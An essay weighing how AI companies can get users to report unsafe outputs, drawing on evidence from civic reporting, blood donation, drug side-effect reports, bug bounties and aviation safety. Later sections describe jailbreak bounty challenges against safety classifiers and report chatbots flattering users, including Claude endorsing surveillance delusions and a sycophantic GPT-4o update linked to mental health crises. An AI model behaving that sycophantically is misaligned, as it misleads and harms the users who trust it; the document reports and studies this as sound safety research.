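Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019), in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, tested what happens when a city responds directly to people who report problems. They recruited people in Kampala, Uganda, to send text messages about rubbish in their neighbourhoods. Each of 2,866 people received 15 requests for information over eight weeks in 2016. In randomly chosen neighbourhoods, participants also got weekly texts and a phone call saying the city was using their reports to plan its work, and the city drew up plans to deal with the problems. Elsewhere, participants got no reply, and the city didn't see their reports until the eight weeks were over.

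The responses raised the number of reports by 79% among people who had joined in an earlier round, about seven months before, but had no clear effect among new recruits. The guarded view predicts this difference, because newcomers act on what they hoped for when they signed up and rely on experience later. An AI company that tested outcome notices for a month and saw no change might therefore give up too soon.

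The 79% rise was from a low base and amounted to about 0.7 extra reports per person over the eight weeks. Many people never replied to any of the requests. The responses also brought in proportionally more messages that staff had to clean up or throw away, so a company that answers reports may need to spend more on triage as well as on writing the answers.

Buntaine and colleagues also tried public recognition, telling recruits in some neighbourhoods that a local leader would announce their names at a community meeting. This didn't increase reporting, which is some evidence against relying on reputation, and so indirect reciprocity, as an easier alternative to answering reports. It wasn't a very strong test, because only 38% of the leaders the researchers could reach afterwards had made the announcement, although the recruits had still expected one.

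Five weeks after the reporting ended, people who had received responses didn't trust the government more and weren't more willing to help test another reporting service. The effect seems to have been specific to reporting rubbish. If chatbot users are similar, answering their reports may keep them reporting without making them fonder of the company.

The experiment can't separate the effect of messages from the effect of action, because Buntaine and colleagues deliberately combined them. They thought people wouldn't believe messages without action, and wouldn't connect action with their own reports unless someone told them. Both concerns apply to AI companies. The second is more serious for them, because a user might never ask the same question again and so never see what changed.

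Photos are one way to make hidden work visible. The City of Boston's app for requesting repairs sent some users photos of the work done on their requests. According to *Surfacing the Submerged State* (2020), these users made 60% more requests over the following 13 months than users who got no photos. The effect was largest for people whose earlier requests had received at least a moderately good response. This comparison used the city's own app data and is weaker evidence of cause than the Kampala experiment. A chatbot company could similarly show the parent the old answer beside the corrected one.

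### Telling donors where their blood went

Blood donation gives the clearest evidence about the effect of outcome notices alone. Donors never see who receives their blood, just as the parent never sees the next family that asks about a dose, so the effect of a notice can't be confused with the effect of seeing a problem fixed.

University of Groningen's *Informing donors about the use of their previous donations improves donor retention* (2023) describes studies by Edlira Shehu and colleagues with the Austrian and German Red Cross. In Austria, nearly 75,000 people who had given blood in the previous two years received a message. Some messages only thanked them, while others also told them when a hospital had used their blood and named the hospital. Those who got these details were 10% more likely to donate again. A similar study in Germany covered more than 16,000 people who hadn't donated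 for over two years, and news about their last donation increased donations by more than 11%. Everyone had received a thank-you, so a reminder alone can't explain the difference.

The message also had less effect when it arrived shortly before the donor could next give blood, and the researchers think donors saw it as marketing. An AI company might have the same problem if it told users about a fix in an email that also advertised a subscription.

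*Evaluation of the impact of a personalised post-donation SMS* (Gemelli, Carver and colleagues, 2017), an Australian study with a less careful comparison, followed 2,605 donors who got a text naming the hospital or town that had received their blood. Within a year 70.3% had donated again, compared with 62.6% of donors who got no text. Some of the gap may come from the text reminding people to donate. The text helped to retain newer donors but had no effect on experienced ones, whereas the Austrian and German research found a stronger effect among experienced donors. It is therefore hard to predict whether outcome notices would have more effect on first-time or regular reporters.

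These notices may not work through generalised reciprocity. *Improving Blood Donor Retention and Donor Relationships with Past Donation Use Appeals* found in an online experiment that news about a past donation made people more willing to give again, partly because they felt the blood service was investing in its relationship with them. That is closer to direct reciprocity between a donor and an organisation. An AI company might likewise get more reports by answering them, without strengthening any sense of obligation among its users.

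### Notices in online games

Online games resemble chatbots more closely, since a private company runs the service and users report problems through a menu, but the evidence from them is much poorer. In January 2018, Jeff Kaplan, who directed the game *Overwatch*, announced that players were reporting 20% more bad behaviour and that abusive chat had fallen by 17%. Sinclair explains in *Overwatch director says toxicity not solved, but improving* that Blizzard, the game's maker, had recently begun to tell players when it acted on their reports, to warn offenders, and to let console players report others. Game Informer's *Blizzard Is Aggressively Pursuing Eliminating Toxicity In Overwatch* (2018) suggested that the new console button might account for a decent portion of the change. Blizzard's figures therefore can't separate the effect of the notices from that of the other changes.

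Outcome notices in games can contain very little information. Rocket League (2018), a football game played with cars, announced that it would tell players when a report had led to action but not which player it concerned. This protects the other player's privacy, but someone who reports three people and gets one notice can't tell which report succeeded. If they hear nothing, they don't know whether the company rejected the report, lost it or hasn't read it yet. A chatbot company has less need for this secrecy, because there is usually no other user to protect.

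### Patients who report side effects

Reports of drug side effects are closest to the parent's case. A member of the public suspects that a product has harmed them and warns an authority that may be able to protect others.

Many patients who report side effects give reasons like those of people who flag posts. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a survey sent to 1,370 people who had reported side effects to a Dutch centre. About three-quarters replied. About 94% agreed that reports can prevent harm to other people, 91% felt responsible for reporting, and 93% intended to report in future. In *Barriers and enablers of adverse drug event reporting in South Africa*, 92% of 117 people who had reported said that the chance to help keep others safe had influenced them, though 31 of the 117 were health professionals.

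These percentages may exaggerate the motive, and concern for oneself was also common. In South Africa, 88% said worry about what was happening to them had influenced their decision. *Consumers' knowledge and experiences of adverse drug reaction reporting in Australia* asked 145 people why they had reported. The most common reason, chosen by 45%, was worry about their own situation.

A small Dutch study gives only mixed support to the guarded view, which might lead one to expect that patients badly want a reply. *Medical students as adverse drug event managers, learning about side effects* asked 62 patients about reporting reactions that had put people in hospital. All 62 rated preventing a similar reaction in others as a relevant or extremely relevant motive. Receiving a personal feedback letter was relevant to 24, irrelevant to 26 and neither to 12. However, these patients were rating reasons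 to report, and the study did not test whether a letter would lead them to report again. Their ratings may not predict that, since blood donors might also have said that they didn't need a text about their donation.

People who don't report often have reasons that no reply could address. Of 254 Australians who hadn't reported a side effect they experienced, 39% thought it wasn't serious enough and 35% didn't know how to report it. *Factors that influence patient and public adverse drug reaction reporting*, a review of earlier research, found four studies in which people thought reporting was the job of health professionals, and only one in which they expected their reports to have no impact. A participant in *Consumers' experiences and perspectives on reporting adverse drug reactions using digital tools* saw no need to tell anyone about a side effect that was already known. Chatbot users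 might similarly assume that the company already knows about a bad answer. Better outcome notices would do little to encourage someone who has never sent a report, unless the company also made its results public.

Most side effects never reach the authorities. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies in 12 countries, in which a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The median was 85% for particular serious reactions to particular drugs. Much of this research concerns doctors and other professionals, who know more about medicines than patients do. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% of Canada's 674 cases in six years, about 27, reached the national reporting programme.

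A few reports can still be useful. If several of those 27 named the same drug, investigators would have good reason to look into it, because the illness is so rare. They couldn't tell how common the reaction was, and they might miss a drug that made a common illness slightly more frequent. Despite the missing reports, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes voluntary reporting as cost-effective.

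An AI company can test a reported error more easily than a drug regulator can. Once the parent has reported the wrong dose, staff can ask the model the same question a thousand times and count the mistakes, whereas a regulator can't give a suspect drug to a thousand people to see who falls ill. One clear report may therefore be enough when an error is easy to reproduce. Keeping every reporter loyal matters more for harms that develop over long, personal conversations, which are harder for staff to recreate.

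### When the honest answer is no

A company can't act on every report. Some answers that alarm users will be correct, and some real errors will be too rare or difficult to fix. If the company reported outcomes honestly, it would often have to tell users that nothing had changed. According to the calculus of participation, this could lower their estimate of *P* and discourage them from reporting. The company might therefore conclude that it is better not to tell users the outcome.

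Research on suggestion schemes, however, suggests that replies help keep people contributing. *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed* examined ideas that more than 1.3 million people had sent to 70,159 organisations. Newcomers were more willing to submit another idea after an explicit rejection than after no reply, especially if the rejection included an explanation. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *In Crowdsourcing, You Have to Know How to Say "No Thanks"*, 88% of people got no response to their first idea, and even a bare "no" kept people more engaged than silence. But the organisations chose whom to answer, and they may have replied to the people who seemed most promising.

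The wording of a rejection also matters. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, turns away some questions from new users. In *Rejecting and Retaining New Contributors in Open Knowledge Collaboration*, Aaltonen and Wattal (2020) compared newcomers before and after a sudden change in how the site presented these rejections. They found that rejections drove fewer newcomers away when they seemed more legitimate. This is better evidence of cause, because the site changed the notice for everyone at once. The study doesn't show that a well-presented rejection is as encouraging as a success.

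These findings may not carry over fully to safety reports. Someone whose idea for a new shampoo is politely refused loses very little, but a parent who learns that the company won't change a dose they believe is dangerous may decide that the company is reckless. A friendly explanation could make the parent think even worse of the company if the explanation is wrong.

Published totals can also contain bad news. In another part of *Surfacing the Submerged State*, Boston residents who used a website showing repair requests and the city's work on them became 14% more trusting of the government. Residents who also saw the growing backlog of unmet requests were neither more nor less trusting than people who saw none of this information, so the bad news seems to have cancelled the benefit of openness. This part of the study measured trust and support, so it doesn't show whether honest totals affect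 how much people report.

Rejecting reports also risks encouraging the people who send weak ones. Rotterdam School of Management describes research by Deichmann on employees' suggestions, which found that people whose ideas had failed were more likely to submit again, up to about 27 rejections. Their later ideas were also more likely to fail. People with successful ideas returned less often, but their later ideas did well. If chatbot users behave the same way, a company that politely declines weak reports may receive more of them, unless it also explains what would have made the reports useful.

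## The view that reporting needs pay, protection or legal duty

Replies, photos and thank-you texts are ways of getting more out of people's goodwill. Supporters of pay, protection or legal duty think safety shouldn't depend on goodwill. They see reporting a dangerous answer as work that the company profits from and that some users do far more of than others.

Unpaid work adds up when many people do it. In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) estimated that Reddit's volunteer moderators put in at least 466 hours a day, worth about $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of the company's 2019 revenue. Sending a safety report takes much less time than moderating a forum, but it draws the same complaint about unpaid work. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed made that complaint when they objected to treating flagging as an obligation.

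The burden of reporting is also uneven, because groups often targeted for abuse have the most to flag. A platform that relies on volunteers therefore gets the most unpaid work from the people it protects least. Payment could in principle bring in users who are less civic-minded than those who reported to the German portal.

Payment adds a term to *pv* > *c*, the condition under which a purely self-interested user reports:

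*pv* + *qm* > *c*

Here *m* is the payment and *q* is the chance of getting it. Someone who gains nothing from a fix will still report if *qm* is large enough. But for most chatbot users *q* is close to zero, because the programmes that pay for safety flaws don't cover the kinds of problems they find.

### Bounties for safety flaws

A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who find and report a flaw. Software companies have long offered bounties for security flaws, and AI developers now offer them for some safety problems.

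OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers attacks that hijack an AI agent (a system that acts for its user, such as by browsing the web), harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents, leaks of the company's secrets, and ways around its account bans. To qualify, a hijack has to work at least half the time. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, reported a top payment of $7,500, while OpenAI was paying up to $100,000 for security flaws. By November the security programme offered up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

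The largest safety rewards are for universal jailbreaks in biology. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give answers it should refuse, and a universal one works for many questions. In July OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000. Both companies choose participants from applicants and make them sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience. Anthropic's participants may not describe a jailbreak in public without permission, even after the company has fixed it.

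Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explained that an earlier round was invite-only so that the company could give timely feedback. Invited experts may therefore receive the answers that the guarded view recommends, but partly because the company excludes everyone else.

Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products and had paid more than $430,000 in total when it announced its dedicated AI bug bounty programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injections (hidden instructions that take over a model). Google still encourages researchers to report these problems, so it also relies on goodwill for much of what a safety researcher might find.

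Bounties attract serious effort. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people in one challenge spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype defence, an average of at least 16 hours each. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that a later challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a borderline universal one. Four teams shared $55,000. Bounties pay only for success, so the other participants were unpaid, and the complaint about unpaid labour still applies to them.

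The parent who got a wrong painkiller dose from the model has little chance of being one of them. OpenAI's safety programme does consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. But the parent has seen one bad answer, doesn't know how often the model repeats it, and can't say what OpenAI should change.

Most AI companies are no more open to reports of unsafe output. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Hallucinations, or false statements by a model, were in scope only 17% of the time and harmful output 45%, compared with 91% for ordinary security flaws. A wrong dose would probably count as a hallucination. Yet most of the public incidents the paper matched to these companies concerned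 unsafe content, so companies are least likely to offer bounties for the harms that are most often in the news.

Companies have some reason to be cautious about paying for reports. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* notes that staff sometimes cannot reproduce bad behaviour even from a clear report with a video, partly because closely related models can respond differently. If a company paid for every alarming answer, people could also keep asking a model about medicines until it made a mistake and then claim the payment.

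### Immunity for pilots

Protection encourages reporting by lowering *c*, the cost to the reporter. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funds it.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports the following year.

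Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46F*, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The violation must be unintentional, and it can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also have found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The FAA doesn't use the report itself as evidence against the pilot unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

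The report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and send it back, which gives the pilot proof of reporting on time. Before the report enters the database, they remove the names of people and companies and generalise or delete dates and other identifying details.

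NASA shares the lessons from reports by alerting the FAA and others in the industry to urgent hazards, opening the database to the public, and printing extracts in a monthly newsletter called *CALLBACK*. Reading it regularly reminds pilots that they benefit from strangers' reports. Generalised reciprocity needs this experience, which chatbot users lack. The system has received about two million reports, but pilots get both the immunity and the newsletter, so the total can't show which matters more.

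Immunity would do little for the parent, who has done nothing wrong. It could matter more to someone who asks a chatbot how to take an illegal drug safely and gets advice that could kill them. Reporting the answer shows the company what they asked, and OpenAI may restrict the accounts of people who break its rules. An outside body that removed names before passing reports on could reassure such users. So could a promise that nobody would lose an account over a conversation they had reported.

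The incentive would probably still be weaker than in aviation, because a pilot may save their career by reporting, while a chatbot user can usually avoid trouble by telling nobody. Pilots also know the rules well enough to realise when they have broken one.

### Standard reports and safe harbour

Researchers who test AI models are more like pilots, because their work can break a company's rules. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous medical advice may be violating its terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued even if they find a real problem.

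Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed three changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would send standard flaw reports, with details such as which system they tested, what it did and how to reproduce it. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbour, a commitment not to take action against people who follow agreed rules of good-faith research. A shared centre would pass each report to every company affected, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

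*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) had made the legal argument a year earlier. It cited a precedent from ordinary computer security, the US Department of Justice's 2022 announcement that prosecutors should not charge good-faith researchers. A company's promise offers only limited protection, because knowingly asking a model for some kinds of content, particularly images or video, can be illegal in certain places, and only governments can protect researchers from that legal risk.

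Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since built a reporting form along similar lines in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited a particular flaw. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form for reporting content was the closest to what an ordinary user would fill in. It offered neither anonymity nor a route to public disclosure, and Longpre and colleagues found no arrangement for sharing its reports with other organisations.

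The forms also varied widely in length. One of OpenAI's had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Companies want to know the exact model, its version and how the person reached it, because these affect what they have to fix, but each extra question makes a reporter more likely to give up. FLARE-AI requires six fields, shows others only when they are relevant, and can send one report to several organisations. A button inside a chatbot could make reporting easier still for the parent by attaching the model's version automatically.

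These proposals would mostly help people who already want to report and know how to test a model. They would make expert reports safer to send and easier to use, but they would not make a parent who has never heard of a flaw report more likely to write one.

### Duties on companies

A law requiring users to report would be almost impossible to enforce, since nobody could prove, for example, that a parent had recognised a wrong dose in an AI's answer and kept quiet. Legal duties therefore fall on companies. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

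Medicine shows how such a duty can make voluntary reports more useful. US drug companies must file reports with the Food and Drug Administration on the side effects that patients and doctors tell them about, and most of the reports the agency receives come through companies. An AI company under a similar duty would have to pass on a serious report about a wrong dose, but someone would still have to volunteer that report unless the company's own monitoring caught the error.

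### Badges, upvotes and privileges

Recognition costs less than payment, but the evidence so far on whether it motivates reporting is mixed. Promising to announce reporters' names had no effect in Kampala, while verified users on Weibo seemed to report partly for their reputation.

An experiment on Stack Overflow was more encouraging. Jiang (2024), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, studied 12,182 people who had recently answered programming questions and gave a random subset one anonymous upvote. The upvote raised their chance of answering another question by about 15%, and the effect lasted at least four months. It was strongest among people with low to moderate experience, and answer quality didn't fall.

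An upvote on Stack Overflow raises the poster's reputation score, which unlocks privileges such as editing other people's posts. To separate recognition from privileges, Jiang built a statistical model of people's decisions. Removing the value of privileges from the model left contributions at 84% of their usual level, while removing social motives cut them to 26%. But social motives included altruism and the pleasure of helping as well as status. An upvote also tells someone that their answer was useful, much as an outcome notice does, so the experiment supports the guarded view at least as well as it supports badges.

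Badges can also stop working once people have earned them. Jiang cites a study by Gallus in which symbolic awards kept volunteers on Wikipedia for longer, but also one by Goes and colleagues in which contributions dropped after people reached a reward. If an AI company gave a badge for sending 50 reports, it would encourage trivial ones. A badge for confirmed reports would require the company to check each report and tell the reporter the result, which it might do more cheaply without the badge.

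### Does payment drive out goodwill?

The main objection to paying for reports is crowding out, in which an offer of money weakens a person's moral or social motive for doing something. If crowding out were strong, a company could get fewer reports by offering a small payment than by offering none.

The classic case is blood donation, which Richard Titmuss studied in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) by comparing Britain, where people gave blood without pay, with the United States, where many sold it. He argued that a market in blood discourages people from giving and makes the supply more dangerous, because people who need the money have a reason to hide an illness. The countries differed in many other ways, so his comparison couldn't isolate the effect of payment.

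Mellström and Johannesson (2008) tested the first claim in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*. They invited 262 Swedish students to take the health examination needed to become a donor. They offered one group nothing, another 50 kronor (about $7), and a third the choice of keeping the 50 kronor or giving it to a children's cancer charity. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered payment, and 53% agreed when they could give the money away. The offers had no clear effect on men or on the sample as a whole.

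Larger trials with the American Red Cross found the opposite. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Lacetera, Macis and Slonim combined records from nearly 14,000 blood drives with a field experiment. Rewards attracted more donors, and more valuable rewards had a larger effect, without raising the share of people who were ineligible to give. But many of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive that offered no reward. In *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the same researchers offered people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. Donations rose, dipped briefly after the offer ended, and showed no lasting change, whereas they should have stayed lower if payment had destroyed people's goodwill.

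*Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) pooled earlier studies and found no clear effect of financial incentives on people's willingness to give. Differences between the Swedish and American studies may help explain their conflicting results. The Swedish students were deciding whether to become donors, while the Red Cross mostly approached people who had given before and perhaps felt less need to prove their motives. The students were also offered cash, while the Americans were offered gift cards. In an Italian survey by Lacetera and Macis, a substantial share of donors said they would stop giving if they were paid ten euros in cash, but not if they received a voucher of the same value. The Swedish experiment was also small enough that chance could have exaggerated the drop among women.

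There is also some evidence from free software development, which is closer to safety reporting. Jiang cites research by Conti and colleagues in which money weakened developers' social motives and drew their effort away from tasks that helped the community.

None of these studies tested payment for reporting AI outputs. They suggest it would be less risky for an AI company to give an occasional voucher to people whose reports proved useful than to advertise a few dollars to everyone. The company could also let reporters send the money to charity, since that option removed the fall among the Swedish women. But many bounty hunters would never have spent 16 hours testing a model out of duty, so paying them may displace little goodwill.

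### Junk reports and good ones

Recent experience with bounties fits Titmuss's second worry, that money attracts people with a reason to hide defects, better than his first. People can now use AI to write a plausible report in minutes without checking whether the flaw exists. This brings *c* in the inequality above close to zero, so even a tiny chance of payment makes a report worth sending.

The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program used in phones, cars and televisions, which began paying for security reports in 2019. Its founder, Stenberg, says the bounty uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000, or roughly $1,150 per flaw. More than 15% of reports used to be right, but in 2025 the figure fell below 5%. Even with a one in twenty chance of being right, a report was worth over $50 on average, and someone using a chatbot could produce one in a few minutes.

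Curl tried to keep its bounty while getting rid of junk reports. According to LWN, a free-software news site, curl asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, though public shaming helped a little. Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, and other programmes soon had similar trouble. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reported that submissions to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for OpenAI and others, more than quadrupled in three weeks in March, and most were false or poor. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.

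At first, ending payment seemed to work. Stenberg wrote that the flood had "dried out substantially", although curl had also moved to a different reporting website, which may have deterred some people. In March it returned to its old platform but still did not pay for reports. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by late April junk was no longer a problem and the share of reports confirmed was back to 15% to 16%. But curl was getting about twice as many reports as in 2025, and people had used AI for almost all of them.

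The end of payment does not fully explain why the reports improved. When asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Payment may not fully explain the earlier junk reports either. Stenberg acknowledged that other free software projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no similar rise in junk.

Unpaid channels also get junk. The Linux kernel's security mailing list doesn't pay for reports. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), the maintainer Willy Tarreau said that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week, an increase he attributed to AI junk. In 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day. Most were now correct, but different people kept reporting the same bug, and the list needed more maintainers to handle the reports. People may send junk reports for credit,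 to promote a tool, or because they believe what the AI told them.

Good reports can be as exhausting as bad ones when they arrive faster than people can handle them. Curl's unpaid volunteers and staff stopped accepting security reports throughout July 2026 to rest, and Stenberg (2026) called it possibly their best decision in a long while. People were still reporting important flaws without pay. In October curl prepared to fix 22 of them, including one it rated high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021.

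A chatbot company's unpaid channel is probably less exposed to people chasing money, but people with other motives could still abuse it. For example, someone who wanted a company to change its policy on a political topic could have an AI agent file thousands of complaints. Unlike a report to curl, a report made inside the chatbot can include the real conversation, so staff can see that the model gave the answer without relying on the reporter's account. They would still have to work out whether the answer was dangerous, and whether the user had spent an hour coaxing the model into giving it.

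## The view that users miss the most serious harms

On this view, users don't see much of what is unsafe in AI outputs, or they see it and don't mind. Money, thanks and a sense of duty can only influence people who have noticed that something is wrong, so the debate about motives is largely irrelevant.

Unlike the other views, this one rests mainly on evidence from AI products, including the case of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. But that evidence is about ratings and public complaints, which only indirectly indicate whether people would send a safety report.

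### How an unsafe output looks to the user

A user may dislike an unsafe output, such as a racist joke. They may enjoy it, as when a chatbot calls a reckless business plan brilliant. They may have asked for it to harm someone else, like a fraudster who requests a hundred love letters. Or they may not recognise the problem, like a parent who believes a chatbot that gives the wrong dose for a painkiller.

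Voluntary reporting mainly captures outputs that users dislike. Users have no reason to report flattery they enjoy, help with a fraud they are committing, or a wrong medicine dose for their child that they believe is correct. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had flagged posts they judged to be wrong, so even the best evidence of users' goodwill concerns content they disliked.

Users can realise later that an output was unsafe. The owner of the reckless business may want to report the praise after losing their savings, and the parent may hear the right dose from a pharmacist. By then the harm may already have happened, and the user has to go back to an old conversation to report the output.

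Voluntary reporting is least likely to catch outputs that people request in order to harm others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of romance scams and covert influence operations. The victim of a romance scam might want to complain, but sees only messages from someone who claims to love them. They can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the messages, or which one, and are more likely to contact their bank or the police than an AI company.

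### Harmful conversations that users liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper is about "situational disempowerment", which happens when someone's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead to one of these outcomes.

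The researchers graded the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, a chatbot might fail to correct a mistaken statistic in a mild case, and confirm a delusion or make up information in a severe one. In a severe case for value judgements, a user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI. In a severe case for actions, a user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

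Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. Over 95% of Opus's grades came within one level of a human's grade, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The filter wrongly removed just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. It also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the results don't cover outputs that people request in order to harm others.

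Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development.

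When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it did so more often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought than by inventing facts, which was rare. In some conversations it told users they were right that they were the targets of organised surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Users usually asked for this reassurance and built on it, and in most cases the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users who get the agreement they were looking for are unlikely to see the answer as a fault.

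Ratings fit this explanation. The researchers graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of potential, moderate and severe cases got a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations in general. The pattern was similar across subjects, so kinder ratings from people who ask about relationships don't fully explain it.

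Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In the main sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some people ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed the theories. Others sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and regretted it, with typical reactions including "It wasn't me."

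In the rated sample, users gave far fewer thumbs up than average to conversations in which they seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, but more than average to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This difference makes sense because someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone with a false belief thinks it is true.

But the method partly explains the drop. The researchers often relied on a user's expressions of regret to identify actions and judgements that went against the user's values, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. The researchers also saw only what users said in the same conversation, so someone who regretted a message the next day and never told Claude would not have counted as harmed.

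Ratings also can't show how many people would send a safety report. Users choose which conversations to rate, and the users who leave ratings may be unusual. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so someone may have approved of 20 useful answers and overlooked a harmful one. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a less agreeable answer. Even when most ratings were thumbs up, some were thumbs down, and any of those could have led to a report. The findings are good evidence that many users don't object to these conversations, but they don't rule out that some do.

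The mix of feedback can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. Over the year, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, but users may have had fewer basic mistakes to complain about as models improved, so troubling conversations made up more of the feedback. A company that relied only on feedback could mistake such a shift for a rise in harm.

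These conversations could become more common if developers trained models on their high ratings. To test this, the researchers used a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, to choose among Claude's answers to 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering replies. Developers had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. The preference model was therefore less biased towards such replies than raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem.

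### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used ratings as a reward signal, had a clearer problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the update, which staff called HH, was the most popular of several candidate versions OpenAI tested on users. People were also more likely to come back to it every day.

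The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test to support their judgement. The company released HH anyway because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Public complaints helped reverse the decision. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update and immediately complained that it was absurdly flattering. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

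It is hard to say how much the complaints mattered, because OpenAI was also monitoring internal signals and how people used the update. The company didn't mention safety reports in its accounts, so the episode is better evidence for public complaint than for a private reporting button. When people post examples online, they can see that a chatbot is praising everyone, which is hard to notice from your own conversations alone. It also helped that the flattery was ridiculous enough to make fun of.

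Milder flattery remained after OpenAI went back to a version from March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases weren't all due to one update, but they suggest that public ridicule drew attention to the most obvious flattery and missed much of the serious harm.

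One of the first warnings had come from pleased users. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. The users weren't trying to report a danger, but readers who noticed what the emails had in common could see one. The users probably wouldn't have sent these messages through a form labelled "Safety or Legal concern".

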